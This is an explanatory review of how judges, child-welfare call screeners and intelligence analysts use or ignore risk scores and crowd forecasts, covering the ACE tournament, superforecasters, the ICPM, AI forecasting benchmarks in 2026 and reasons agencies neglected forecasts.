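Judges also used scores to explain their decisions to other people. In most of the hearings Esthappan watched, the judge began by announcing that a validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. Judges who departed from a score would say they were doing so "despite" it and add a brief moral comment on the case. A judge whom the study calls Judge Hall admitted that when a victim wanted the defendant locked up, he sometimes used the score to justify a bond he intended to set. Judges in the southern court had a rule, named after the local newspaper, against decisions that might appear in the next day's edition.

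This supports Albright's explanation for the Kentucky results, that a recommendation protects judges from blame. Her court records could show that judges' decisions changed, but not what worried them. Some of the agreement between scores and decisions in court records may also come from judges who had already decided to release someone and then cited a low score.

Esthappan goes further and argues that judges used scores to legitimise harsh decisions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Judge Hall used the score to defend a lenient decision, and in Kentucky and Utah the tools' advice made judges more lenient. Esthappan acknowledges that the study does not systematically measure how judges' use of scores affected their decisions.

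Judges in the southern court, who barely knew the pretrial officers preparing the scores, were more sceptical of the scores than judges elsewhere. It is reasonable for judges to care who prepares a score. Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions across eight US jurisdictions, notes that pretrial officers can override the tool too. Esthappan cites earlier studies in which court officers adjusted their inputs to bring the result closer to their own view. A court's records may therefore show a judge accepting a tool's advice when that advice really came from a colleague.

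### What judges think the score leaves out

The judges in the four courts said that scores could be too high or too low. In an interview, one whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, whose long criminal record produced a high score. She refused to impose the strict conditions that the pretrial officers recommended. She also worried that scores ignored especially dangerous weapons, such as guns with extended magazines. Months later, Esthappan watched her handle six cases in half an hour using a standard script. In the seventh, the defence lawyer cited the defendant's low score, and she interrupted to order detention because the case involved a gun of that kind.

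Other judges object that a prediction leaves out part of what they are deciding. For *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021), DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges who used the PSA in three jurisdictions. The judges found it hard to reconcile the tool's statistics with what they were trying to learn about a defendant's life. They also used past crimes and violence to judge how blameworthy someone was. A PSA score is based partly on the same past crimes, but it only estimates what the person will do next.

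The "override" in the paper's title refers to judges overriding their own thinking. In the model, judges reach a quick, intuitive view and should then check it with slower reasoning. DeMichele and colleagues suggest that a risk score could prompt them to do so. They use the model to interpret the interviews but do not test it. This would work only if judges were willing to reconsider after seeing the score, and Judge Hall's account gives some reason to doubt that they are.

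### What call screeners said

Allegheny County hired Hornby Zeller Associates, a consultancy, to study how its hotline introduced the AFST. *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) draws on interviews with 23 staff in July 2016, just before the launch, and two surveys of call screeners afterwards. Screeners weren't surveyed before the launch, so the results can't show how the tool changed their opinions. The table shows how often screeners said they used the score in making a recommendation, excluding referrals that the software flagged for mandatory investigation.

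| Use of the score | September 2016 | Spring 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Always or almost always | 7 | 7 |
| Sometimes | 4 | 6 |
| Never or almost never | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 18 |

Three of the screeners who did not use the score said they had already decided what to recommend before running the tool. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the county introduced the score partly to help when a call gives too little information. Screeners who ran the tool after making up their minds may have ignored the score even in those cases.

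Half of the 18 screeners in the second survey were confident that the AFST could accurately assess risk. It predicts events up to two years ahead and had been in use for less than a year, so nobody could yet have checked its predictions for the families it had scored against what happened to them.

Fifteen of the 18 also said that scores had seemed inaccurate at least occasionally. Some of them were probably right, because the undetected software fault was producing wrong scores at the time.

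Correct scores could also seem wrong because staff used "risk" to mean immediate danger of serious harm, while the tool predicted another report to the hotline or a child's removal from home. A family with a long history and a trivial new allegation could therefore get a high score even when staff saw little immediate danger. Seventeen of the 18 screeners said they understood what the score predicted, but a member of the county's quality and analysis staff told the evaluators that people forgot the score was not about the current allegation.

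The interviews also showed that the screening procedure changed when the tool was launched. Previously, screeners collected information and supervisors decided which families to investigate. Afterwards, screeners had to rate each child's risk and safety, run the tool and make a recommendation, which a supervisor approved or changed. The improvements that Rittenhouse and colleagues found after the launch may therefore be due to the new procedure as well as the score.

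*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) found that the tool was still a source of tension for many workers about five years after its launch. The researchers spent about 37.5 hours at the hotline with nine screeners and four supervisors, asking them to think aloud as they worked. They watched screeners make seven recommendations with the tool and supervisors make 14 decisions.

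How much workers relied on the score depended partly on whether they had information about a family that the tool lacked, and on how they rated its abilities against their own. It also depended on pressure from the organisation over using the tool, and on the gap between what it predicted and what they were trying to decide. Before the launch, screeners rarely learned what happened to the families. Unless that had changed, more experience with the tool could not resolve doubts about its accuracy.

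The tool's developers and the county describe the AFST as a success. *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection*, by Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, attributes this success to the agency's leadership, openness, ethical oversight and work with the community. These efforts seem to have persuaded people outside the hotline. A family court judge told Hornby Zeller Associates that she could not assess the algorithm herself but had confidence in the people who had presented it. Screeners were less convinced, and only 8 of the 18 in the second survey expected the tool to strengthen their work.

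### Objections that better predictions would not answer

The reasons in the first four rows of the table are at least partly about accuracy, and the others are not.

| Reason for setting a score aside | Who gave it | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves out facts, such as a weapon or the help a family is already getting | Bail judges, screeners | Evidence on whether officials use those facts well |
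| Its data are wrong or out of date | Bail judges, screeners | Correcting the records and checking scores regularly |
| It reflects biased policing or poverty | Judges in Pennsylvania and the four bail courts | A better measure of the outcome, since checking against arrests would repeat the bias |
| An experienced judge does better | Judges in Pennsylvania | Comparing judges with the tool on the same cases |
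| It predicts something other than what the official is deciding | PSA judges, screeners | A different tool, or clearer guidance on what the score is for |
| A formula ignores the person's humanity | Judges in Pennsylvania | Probably nothing about the tool's accuracy |
| The official will get the blame | Bail judges | Rules on who answers for a decision that follows the advice |
| Following it causes delay or extra work | Judges and probation officers in Pennsylvania | More staff, or a different procedure |
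| Nobody explained it | Judges in Pennsylvania | Training and a clearer form |

The first reason is the most common one for trusting one's own judgement over a score, but it does not show whether the judgement or the score is better, since most judges in the mid-Atlantic city used such facts badly.

### Comparing the reasons with the records

People may give a reason because it sounds respectable or come up with one after the decision, but other evidence supports several of these accounts. Bail judges said they feared the news coverage if someone they released hurt somebody, and the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did release fewer people after a defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime. The judge who paid attention only to very high and very low scores also seems typical of officials. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers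 Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found the same pattern in transcripts of what caseworkers said to each other while making decisions.

There is less support for judges' claims about their own skill. Some Pennsylvania judges said that a tool might help newer judges but that experienced ones did not need it. In the mid-Atlantic city, years of experience did not predict which judges beat the algorithm, although that study covered bail decisions and Pennsylvania's tool is for sentencing.

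Judges may also overstate how closely they follow a tool. Esthappan cites a national survey in which 79 percent of judges said their decisions always or often matched the tool's recommendations. In the RAND study of court records, only 22 percent of judges agreed with more than 70 percent of the tool's release recommendations. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different courts and "often" is vague.

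Of the reasons judges resist the tool, professional pride is probably the one interviews are most likely to miss. Pruss gives more weight to the tool's uselessness because judges raised it first and mentioned distrust only when she asked further questions. But it is easier for judges to tell a stranger that a tool is useless than to admit that it threatens their authority. Nine of the 15 judges she interviewed said, unprompted, that judges don't like being told what to do, and none of the nine thought this applied to them. However, most of the judges said they followed the state's sentencing guidelines, which also limit their discretion.

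Allegheny County may already have the data to measure how often screeners change their minds after seeing the score, which would be a better test than asking them. At the time of Hornby Zeller Associates' survey of the screeners, the software locked their ratings of a child's risk and safety once they had seen the score, and one screener complained about this. If the county kept those ratings, researchers could compare them with the final recommendations.

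## The forecasting tournaments and how they measured accuracy

Judges and call screeners often thought a score was wrong but had no agreed way to check. A forecasting tournament provides one, because everyone answers the same questions and the organisers score the answers by a single rule. According to Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) in *Forecasting Tournaments*, these contests show which people, teams or algorithms give more accurate probabilities, and on which topics.

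IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, set up the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament to test whether combining the judgements of thousands of analysts would give policymakers better warnings than relying on a few experts (Los Angeles Times, 2012).

### Making political forecasts checkable

ACE's questions had a deadline and a defined outcome, so forecasts could be proved wrong, unlike a forecast that a prime minister's position "looks weak". One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, by resigning, losing a vote or in some other way.

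IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), the call for research teams, set out the rules. Every team would get the same questions, about 100 a year, mostly about events one to twelve months away. Teams could propose questions, but had to name the sources that would settle them. Each team recruited its own volunteers and chose its own way of combining their forecasts. IARPA ruled out paying people for accuracy.

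Volunteers could revise their forecasts until a question closed. IARPA planned to average each team's error over the whole time the question was open, which would reward teams for being accurate early. In an invented example, a question stays open for 100 days and the event happens. A team that says 60 percent for the first 50 days and 90 percent for the rest gets a Brier score of 0.085, where lower is better. A team that says 50 percent for the first 90 days and 100 percent for the last 10 gets 0.225.

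For comparison, the government would recruit a separate control group and average its forecasts. This was a demanding benchmark, because a simple average of many independent forecasts usually beats individual experts. IARPA asked the teams to improve on the control group's score by 20 percent in the first year, 35 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third.

### Training, teams and superforecasters

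Five university-based teams competed, and the Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's experiments during the first two years, on 199 questions that stayed open for 102 days on average. The researchers paid volunteers a flat $150 or $250 a year and randomly assigned them to different working conditions.

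Some volunteers took a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Some volunteers worked alone, while others joined online teams of up to 15 people (25 in the first year) who shared news and criticised each other's reasoning. At the end of the first year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2 percent, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters.

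The table gives average second-year Brier scores for questions that were open at least a month. The researchers used Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, so the scores in the table are half the ones they reported.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, with training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In a team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
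| In a team, with training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, training lowered the score of people working alone by about 8 percent. Working in a team lowered it by 18 percent, and training and teamwork together by 28 percent. The benefit of training may be slightly larger than this, because some people in the untrained group had taken a different course the year before.

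Superforecasters scored about a third lower than trained teams. They did not fall back towards the average in the second year, which they would have done if their first-year success had been luck. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) reports the same result two years running. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which covers 743 participants and more than 150,000 forecasts, found that skill was "surprisingly consistent over time". People with more political knowledge, higher cognitive ability and more open minds tended to do better.

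It is less clear how much of their advantage the superforecasters already had when the researchers picked them. All 60 joined elite teams, so there was no comparison group of equally good forecasters working in ordinary ones. They also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. An intelligence agency that picked its best forecasters but gave them no time to update their forecasts might get a much smaller benefit.

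At least for forecasts over a few months, these results count against Kahneman and Klein's view that political events are too complex to forecast. They also fit the theory of feedback, since volunteers could see their Brier scores. But the questions stayed open for 418 days at most, so we can't tell from the tournament whether anyone is good at predicting events ten years away.

Even the best forecasters missed some events. For one question, forecasters estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. Mellers and colleagues' best forecasters started at about 20 percent, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, slightly worse than untrained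 people working alone, who scored 0.66.

### Turning many forecasts into one

The Good Judgment Project also had to combine its volunteers' forecasts. Mellers and colleagues say that its best algorithm gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted older forecasts, and pushed the combined figure away from 50 percent, a step researchers call extremizing. This simplified version shows how the algorithm works.

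1. Weight the forecasters by their past accuracy and by how recently they updated. Suppose three people put the chance of an event at 80, 65 and 40 percent, and their weights are 50, 40 and 10 percent.
2. Take the weighted average, which is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.70. The plain average would be 0.62.
3. Push the result away from 50 percent with a formula such as

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2} = \frac{0.70^2}{0.70^2+0.30^2} = \frac{0.49}{0.58} \approx 0.84$$

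A forecast of 50 percent stays where it is, and 30 percent becomes 16 percent.

The last step makes the combined forecast more extreme to correct for the fact that each person knows only part of the evidence. Suppose two people start at 50 percent, and each sees a different, independent piece of evidence that moves them to 70 percent. Someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, and arrive at 84 percent. Averaging the two forecasts gives 70 percent, as if the second piece of evidence added nothing.

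If everyone has read the same newspaper article, their agreement isn't additional evidence, and extremizing makes the forecast overconfident. In this example, moving from 70 to 84 percent improves the average Brier score only if such events happen more than about 77 percent of the time. A team therefore has to use past questions to determine how much to extremize.

### What the project beat

After two years, the Good Judgment Project had improved on the control group's Brier score by about 70 percent, twice IARPA's target. If the control group had scored 0.20, for example, the project would have scored 0.06. This is strong evidence that its methods beat a plain average of other forecasters, but it doesn't show that the project beat intelligence analysts.

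People often claim that the Good Judgment Project's volunteers outperformed professionals with access to classified information. The public evidence for this is thin. IARPA's 2010 plan describes the control group only as a separate population that the government would recruit, and does not mention analysts or access to secret material. Mellers and colleagues compare the project's own groups with each other and do not report a comparison with analysts. In a 2016 forum post titled *What was the result of the IARPA prediction contest (2010-2015)?*, someone asked whether there had been a second control group of analysts with classified access and said they could not find a clear account.

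The most obvious source of analysts' probabilities is the classified Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM). The accounts of the tournament described here give no margin for the project's win over it. Even a large margin would mainly reflect a comparison between two crowds whose forecasts were combined differently. The project weighted and extremized its volunteers' forecasts, while the ICPM reported a market price, so the algorithm could explain much of any gap.

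### Analysts' reports against the analysts' market

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared the ICPM with the reports that analysts normally write, which seldom give numbers. In a typical passage, invented for the study, analysts "cannot rule out" a confrontation between two armed groups. The researchers turned 99 such statements from 41 reports into questions for the ICPM. For this example, the question might be whether a clash would kill at least 100 people within a week before a given date.

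Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports then read them and estimated the probability that each one implied. On average, these probabilities were 0.416 away from the outcome, coded 0 or 1, and the ICPM's were 0.302 away. The gap probably isn't due to the market's prices being more recent than the reports, because the ICPM's advantage was smaller for questions posted long after the report came out. When readers took recent events into account in interpreting the reports, the reports' average error fell only to 0.394.

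Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on the study, argued that the conclusion was premature. The five readers had also made their own forecasts before and after reading each report, and Mandel compared the Brier scores.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own view before reading | 0.194 |
| ICPM | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view after reading | 0.150 |

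Individual readers forecasting alone did about as well as the market. After reading the reports, they did somewhat better, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.087). Mandel also found a correlation of 0.52 between readers' own forecasts and the probabilities they attributed to the reports, and suspects that readers partly substituted their own views for those in the reports.

The correlation exaggerates this problem, because any two sensible forecasts of the same events will tend to agree. The average correlation between one reader's own forecasts and another reader's interpretations was 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both came from the same reader. But on 22 of the 83 questions that had at least two readers, their interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more. A policymaker would face the same ambiguity, so Stastny and Lehner have good reason to treat it as a weakness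 of the reports.

The study's calibration figures imply that only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who had answered "0 percent" every time would have had an average error of 0.18, much better than the market or the reports, and a Brier score of about 0.18, roughly level with the market. Those answers would have warned nobody, and nobody knew in advance how few events would happen. Still, both the reports and the market made dramatic events seem too likely. Of the 15 events that the market put between 60 and 80 percent, four happened, though all six that it put above 80 percent did.

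The ICPM's traders were intelligence staff themselves, so the study doesn't show that amateurs beat professionals. It offers some evidence that the agencies could get better forecasts by pooling their analysts' probabilities than by asking them to agree on a text. Mandel proposed a clearer test, in which analysts would answer the same questions in their usual way and through the market.

### AI forecasters in 2026

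Until recently, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems and people on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Some questions come from public forecasting sites, and software generates the rest from sources such as stock prices and economic data. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, an earlier update from the institute, reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points. The institute expected AI to catch up around November 2026.

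It happened sooner by the institute's own measure. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of whether it was less accurate. The test didn't show a difference, but that doesn't establish that the two were equally accurate.

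The comparison also depends on old human forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems answering later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the ACE experiments support its point that people forecast better in teams. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

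Another difficulty is that AI systems see the current market price for some questions and may copy it. According to Good Judgment, one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that no forecaster on ForecastBench had reliably beaten those prices by August. A Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest.

Contests in which people and AI answer the same questions at the same time avoid the problem of old forecasts. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in its seasonal cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among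 the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes such cups as more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests.

AI has therefore probably caught up with very good human forecasters on ordinary questions, though it may not have passed the best teams. It seems to be weaker on conditional questions, such as how a new sanction would change the chance of a war. Researchers who spoke to Astral Codex Ten for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these, and were preparing a benchmark to measure the gap. Officials need conditional forecasts to choose between policies, and IARPA asked the ACE teams for them from the second year.

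## Why intelligence agencies made little use of crowd forecasts

US intelligence agencies paid for crowd forecasts, which combine many people's probabilities into one, for ten years but hardly used them. Researchers could score the recorded forecasts from both the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament and the classified Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM). People who knew these programmes mostly blamed the low use on the agencies' incentives, policymakers' lack of interest and ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were.

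### Two markets and a tournament

In 2003, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the Policy Analysis Market, where people would have traded on geopolitical events much as they trade on commodity prices. US senators condemned it as a market in terrorism and assassination. According to Mandel, it was cancelled a day after the announcement. Nobody had yet tested whether the prices would predict anything, so accuracy played no part in the decision.

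After the ICPM opened in 2010, about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on it, though only several hundred took part regularly. One person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market over its lifetime.

IARPA, which ran the ICPM, develops new methods and relies on other agencies to use them. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, agreed to take over the ICPM but later handed it back. IARPA's leaders then decided that running a finished system was outside their mandate, and the funding ran out in 2020.

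After ACE, agencies circulated the winning team's training module to analysts, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put the tournament's kind of forecast into a finished report, even though the team had beaten the ICPM by 25 to 30 percent. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) takes that figure from an interview with Philip Tetlock, one of the team's leaders.

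Some of the resistance began before there were any results. Tetlock (2015) said in *Superforecasting*, a public talk, that senior intelligence officials had opposed the tournament and that younger staff pushed it through. Mark Lowenthal, a former senior CIA analyst who taught classified courses on intelligence, told the Los Angeles Times in 2012: "Crowds produce riots. Experts produce wisdom."

The ICPM's fate was fairly typical. Ciocca and colleagues list 14 forecasting programmes that US security agencies started between 1994 and 2021, and 12 of them, including the ICPM, had ended by mid-2022. Most were research projects that were meant to end, so closing them was not in itself a failure. The problem was the gap that defence officials call the "valley of death", where a tool is too developed for research agencies to keep funding but not developed enough for anyone else to buy. The one older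 programme still running was the Political Instability Task Force, which uses statistics to study why governments collapse. The CIA has backed it since 1994, though one case is not enough to show that a permanent sponsor is what matters.

### Twenty-five interviews

Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022 to find out why intelligence agencies made little use of crowd forecasts. The interviewees ranged from a regional analyst to a National Security Advisor, and half had worked in government for at least 12 years. The researchers promised them anonymity and asked each a fixed list of questions in a half-hour interview.

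They compared the answers with five possible explanations taken from earlier research on new technology, risk and bureaucracy. An answer could count towards more than one explanation.

| Barrier | Interviewees who raised it | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 14 (56%) | Decision-makers can't act on a numeric probability; the forecasts need a senior champion |
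| Perceived efficacy | 12 (48%) | Analysts and policymakers don't know how accurate the forecasts are |
| Ease of use | 2 (8%) | Busy analysts have no time to try a new platform |
| Lack of transparency | 2 (8%) | People don't trust an unfamiliar method |

The order of the top three means little, because the gap between first and third could easily be chance (p = 0.48). The gap between the top three and the bottom two is much too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

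The wording of the main question may have affected the results. The researchers asked how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes, which prompts answers about offices, budgets and sponsors. They also classified calls for a senior champion as lack of interest, though they could equally have classified them as bureaucratic politics. The 56 percent therefore includes people who may have had no objection to numeric probabilities.

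Samotin and colleagues note three limits of their study. They found interviewees through forecasting projects, academic contacts and personal recommendations, so the group was probably more favourable to crowd forecasting than intelligence staff in general. They started from five explanations and could have missed others. The interviews also record what people believe went wrong, and those beliefs may be mistaken. The researchers say it is unclear how the choice of interviewees would bias the explanations, but supporters of a tool may be quicker to blame the organisation than the tool.

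The white paper by Ciocca and colleagues is probably based on the same interviews as the paper by Samotin and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation. Both report 25 interviews, some of their quotations match almost word for word, and Horowitz is an author of both. But Samotin and colleagues say that all the interviewees knew the forecasting programmes, while Ciocca and colleagues say that some had no experience of geopolitical forecasting. Perry World House, Horowitz's research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, had also advocated crowd forecasting in an earlier white paper, *Keeping Score*, which argued that it would help the US government prepare for crises.

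### Little to gain and something to lose

Interviewees said that analysts work on narrow tasks and get no credit for trying new methods. No agency had the job of introducing analytic tools across the whole intelligence community. "When everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible," one interviewee said. Another thought that nothing would change until a law required it.

Using the forecasts could also be risky for an analyst. A market gives a junior analyst's trade the same standing as a senior one's, which threatens people who have built careers on their expertise. One interviewee suspected that mid-level officials feared a record of their mistakes. The usual wording of intelligence reports makes such a record hard to compile. Under standards the agencies adopted in 2015, an analyst can write "likely" for any probability from 55 to 80 percent without saying which. If the event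 doesn't happen, a forecast of 55 percent has a Brier score, a measure of forecast error, of 0.30, and a forecast of 80 percent has a score of 0.64.

Mandel mentions an earlier study that offers some support for this explanation. It found that intelligence forecasts were more underconfident on issues that were more important to policy, and Mandel suggests that pressure to answer for mistakes might be the reason.

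Thousands of staff volunteered to trade on the ICPM, which is surprising if analysts feared being scored. One interviewee said that many did so because it was interesting and fun. A bad trade lost them only points, while citing the market in a report could raise awkward questions, especially if the price contradicted the analyst's own conclusion. The same interviewee said the market's output was also hard to cite in the form that the agencies require for sources, a mundane obstacle that none of the five explanations quite covers.

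### The wish for a senior champion

Interviewees who said policymakers lacked interest described the forecasts as too technical, or as interesting but irrelevant to the day's decisions. One complained that the designers had tried to make intelligence "more accurate rather than more useful". But policymakers did not simply dislike numbers. According to Ciocca and colleagues, most interviewees would rather read a percentage than a phrase such as "moderately likely", which they took to mean 56 percent on average.

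Most of those who cited lack of interest thought one powerful supporter could overcome it. Someone at the undersecretary level, preferably with a budget, could ask to see the crowd's forecast in every report, and analysts would then supply it. Another interviewee thought a few appearances in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for the president, would make other offices want to use the forecasts too.

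Samotin and colleagues conclude that policymakers' lack of interest is the most basic problem, because a policymaker who championed crowd forecasts would also give analysts a reason to change. This is plausible, but the ICPM once had a central sponsor, the National Intelligence Council, which gave it up. Eight interviewees still named the council as the best host for a future platform, and ten named the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees all the agencies.

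Sixty percent of interviewees supported a firmer rule that would require analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents feared that analysts would treat it as a formality. The rule would work somewhat like Allegheny County's default for high-risk families, which seems to have had a lasting effect on decisions. However, an analyst could comply with a single dismissive sentence.

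### A track record that few people knew

Twelve interviewees said people would have used the forecasts more if they had known how good the forecasts were. One former analyst had thought the market was a pastime for colleagues who "did not have an actual job". Another interviewee thought the agencies had started too early, before Tetlock's 2015 book on superforecasters made crowd forecasting respectable.

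Better publicity might not have been enough. One interviewee argued that a few stories about accurate forecasts that changed a senior official's decision would do more than any rigorous study of accuracy. When the researchers asked what information should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most people wanted to know how the platform worked or who the forecasters were. Samotin and colleagues mention only one who asked about past accuracy. Bail judges in one southern court likewise cared about who had prepared a risk score. Officials with only a few minutes to read a report may have to judge a source by its reputation instead of its record.

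These answers also suggest that transparency matters more than the 8 percent in the table implies. Samotin and colleagues acknowledge that interviewees might have had stronger views about transparency if more people had used the tools.

### Reasons to ignore the forecasts

The agencies may have had good reason to neglect the ICPM, because its accuracy was not well established while it was running. Stastny and Lehner's comparison with intelligence reports came out in 2018, eight years after the market opened, and Mandel disputed it the next year. He noted that traders could choose their topics and when to update their forecasts, whereas analysts normally answer the questions they are given, often at short notice. A policymaker in 2015 could reasonably have doubted that the market would be as good on an urgent question of their own choosing.

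The questions were also narrow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo for the administration that took office in January 2025, says that IARPA's tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and settle over ones more relevant to policy. A minister may want to know whether an ally's government is becoming unreliable, and a forecast of whether its leader will resign by December answers only part of that question.

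Advocates reply that officials should help write the questions. The memo proposes a formal process for turning a policymaker's concern into several questions with clear answers, and a quick way to add more in a crisis. Some interviewees wanted to draw questions from the National Security Strategy or from the tasks that the White House sets. Such questions would probably be harder to score. "Will sanctions weaken the regime?" is more useful than "Will the exchange rate pass 100 by June?", but people may never agree on whether the regime has weakened. A set of small questions about exports, protests and defections would be a compromise, if someone had time to write them and interpret the results as a whole.

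Another objection is that a probability without reasons is hard to act on. If a report puts the chance of a coup at 30 percent because the army is unpaid, a government can consider lending money. If it has only a market's estimate of 30 percent, it has little idea how to respond. According to Mandel, ICPM traders could share their reasons with each other, but one interviewee said the platform did not summarise them for readers. This is a fault of the ICPM's design, not of crowd forecasting. Ciocca and colleagues recommend that future platforms collect forecasters' reasoning, and that analysts use the crowd's number alongside their own written assessment.

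One interviewee raised a more fundamental objection, which was that most major decisions do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 percent. A simple model shows when they do. Suppose that a precaution costs $C$ and would prevent a loss of $L$ if the event happened. The precaution is worth taking when the probability $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose evacuating an embassy would cost $3 million, and an attack on staff who stayed would do the equivalent of $10 million in harm. The government should then evacuate if the chance of an attack is above 30 percent, so it should evacuate at 40 percent and stay at 20 percent. If evacuation cost $1 million, it should evacuate in both cases, and if evacuation cost $6 million, it should stay in both. Across many decisions with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, only one in five would depend on whether the chance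 was 20 or 40 percent.

The interviewee is therefore right about most decisions, but the exceptions can be expensive. In the same model, acting on a forecast of 20 percent when the true chance is 40 percent costs an average of 2 percent of $L$ per decision, including decisions where the error makes no difference. For a loss of $1 billion, that averages $20 million per decision. Samotin and colleagues add that even the difference between crowd forecasts of 30 and 35 percent is informative, and that precise probabilities have influenced national security professionals in some experiments.

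However, supporters sometimes overstate the value of better forecasts. The Federation of American Scientists quotes Jason Matheny, then chief executive of the research organisation RAND, who argued that forecasting the results of strategies one percentage point more accurately would be worth tens of billions of dollars, because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions. This is true if one point more accuracy means one more correct decision in every hundred of that size. If it means moving a probability one point closer to the truth, the average gain in the model above is only about $100 million on a stake of $2 trillion.

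These replies are a stronger argument for building a better platform than for using the ICPM as it was. They also depend on the probabilities being accurate, which is harder to establish for unusual, high-stakes events than for tournament questions.

### Cosmic Bazaar and the American successors

Britain opened its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies use it to forecast questions such as whether China will invade Taiwan by a given date, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). They state probabilities directly instead of trading, and the site ranks them by accuracy. Forecasters are anonymous and get no reward except their ranking, which may make them less afraid of being scored.

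Ciocca and colleagues present Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model for the United States, mainly because so many people take part. Within a year, 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, and by November 2021 the total had reached 19,000, or about 1,000 a month. The ICPM had collected 190,000 forecasts by early 2018, roughly 2,000 a month, but hardly anyone cited them. Participation is therefore a poor sign of whether a platform influences decisions. Ciocca and colleagues also say that Cosmic Bazaar shows how accurate such forecasts tend to be, but they give no accuracy scores and no count of the reports that used the forecasts.

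Other European governments were trying similar methods by 2021. The Economist reported that several Czech agencies were taking part in public tournaments and that another country had run a classified one. It found no active tournaments in the American intelligence agencies, although some continued in the Pentagon and elsewhere.

The National Intelligence Council tried again soon afterwards. In February 2022, a University of Maryland laboratory and Cultivate Labs, the company that wrote Cosmic Bazaar's software, launched a public forecasting site for a project called INFER. It began with questions about emerging technology, such as AI and quantum computing. The project planned to add two more platforms that year, which would include civilian agencies, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. But in its memo for the 2025 administration, the Federation of American Scientists still asked the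 Director of National Intelligence's office to "resume" its work on crowd forecasting, and blamed the earlier failures largely on internal politics.

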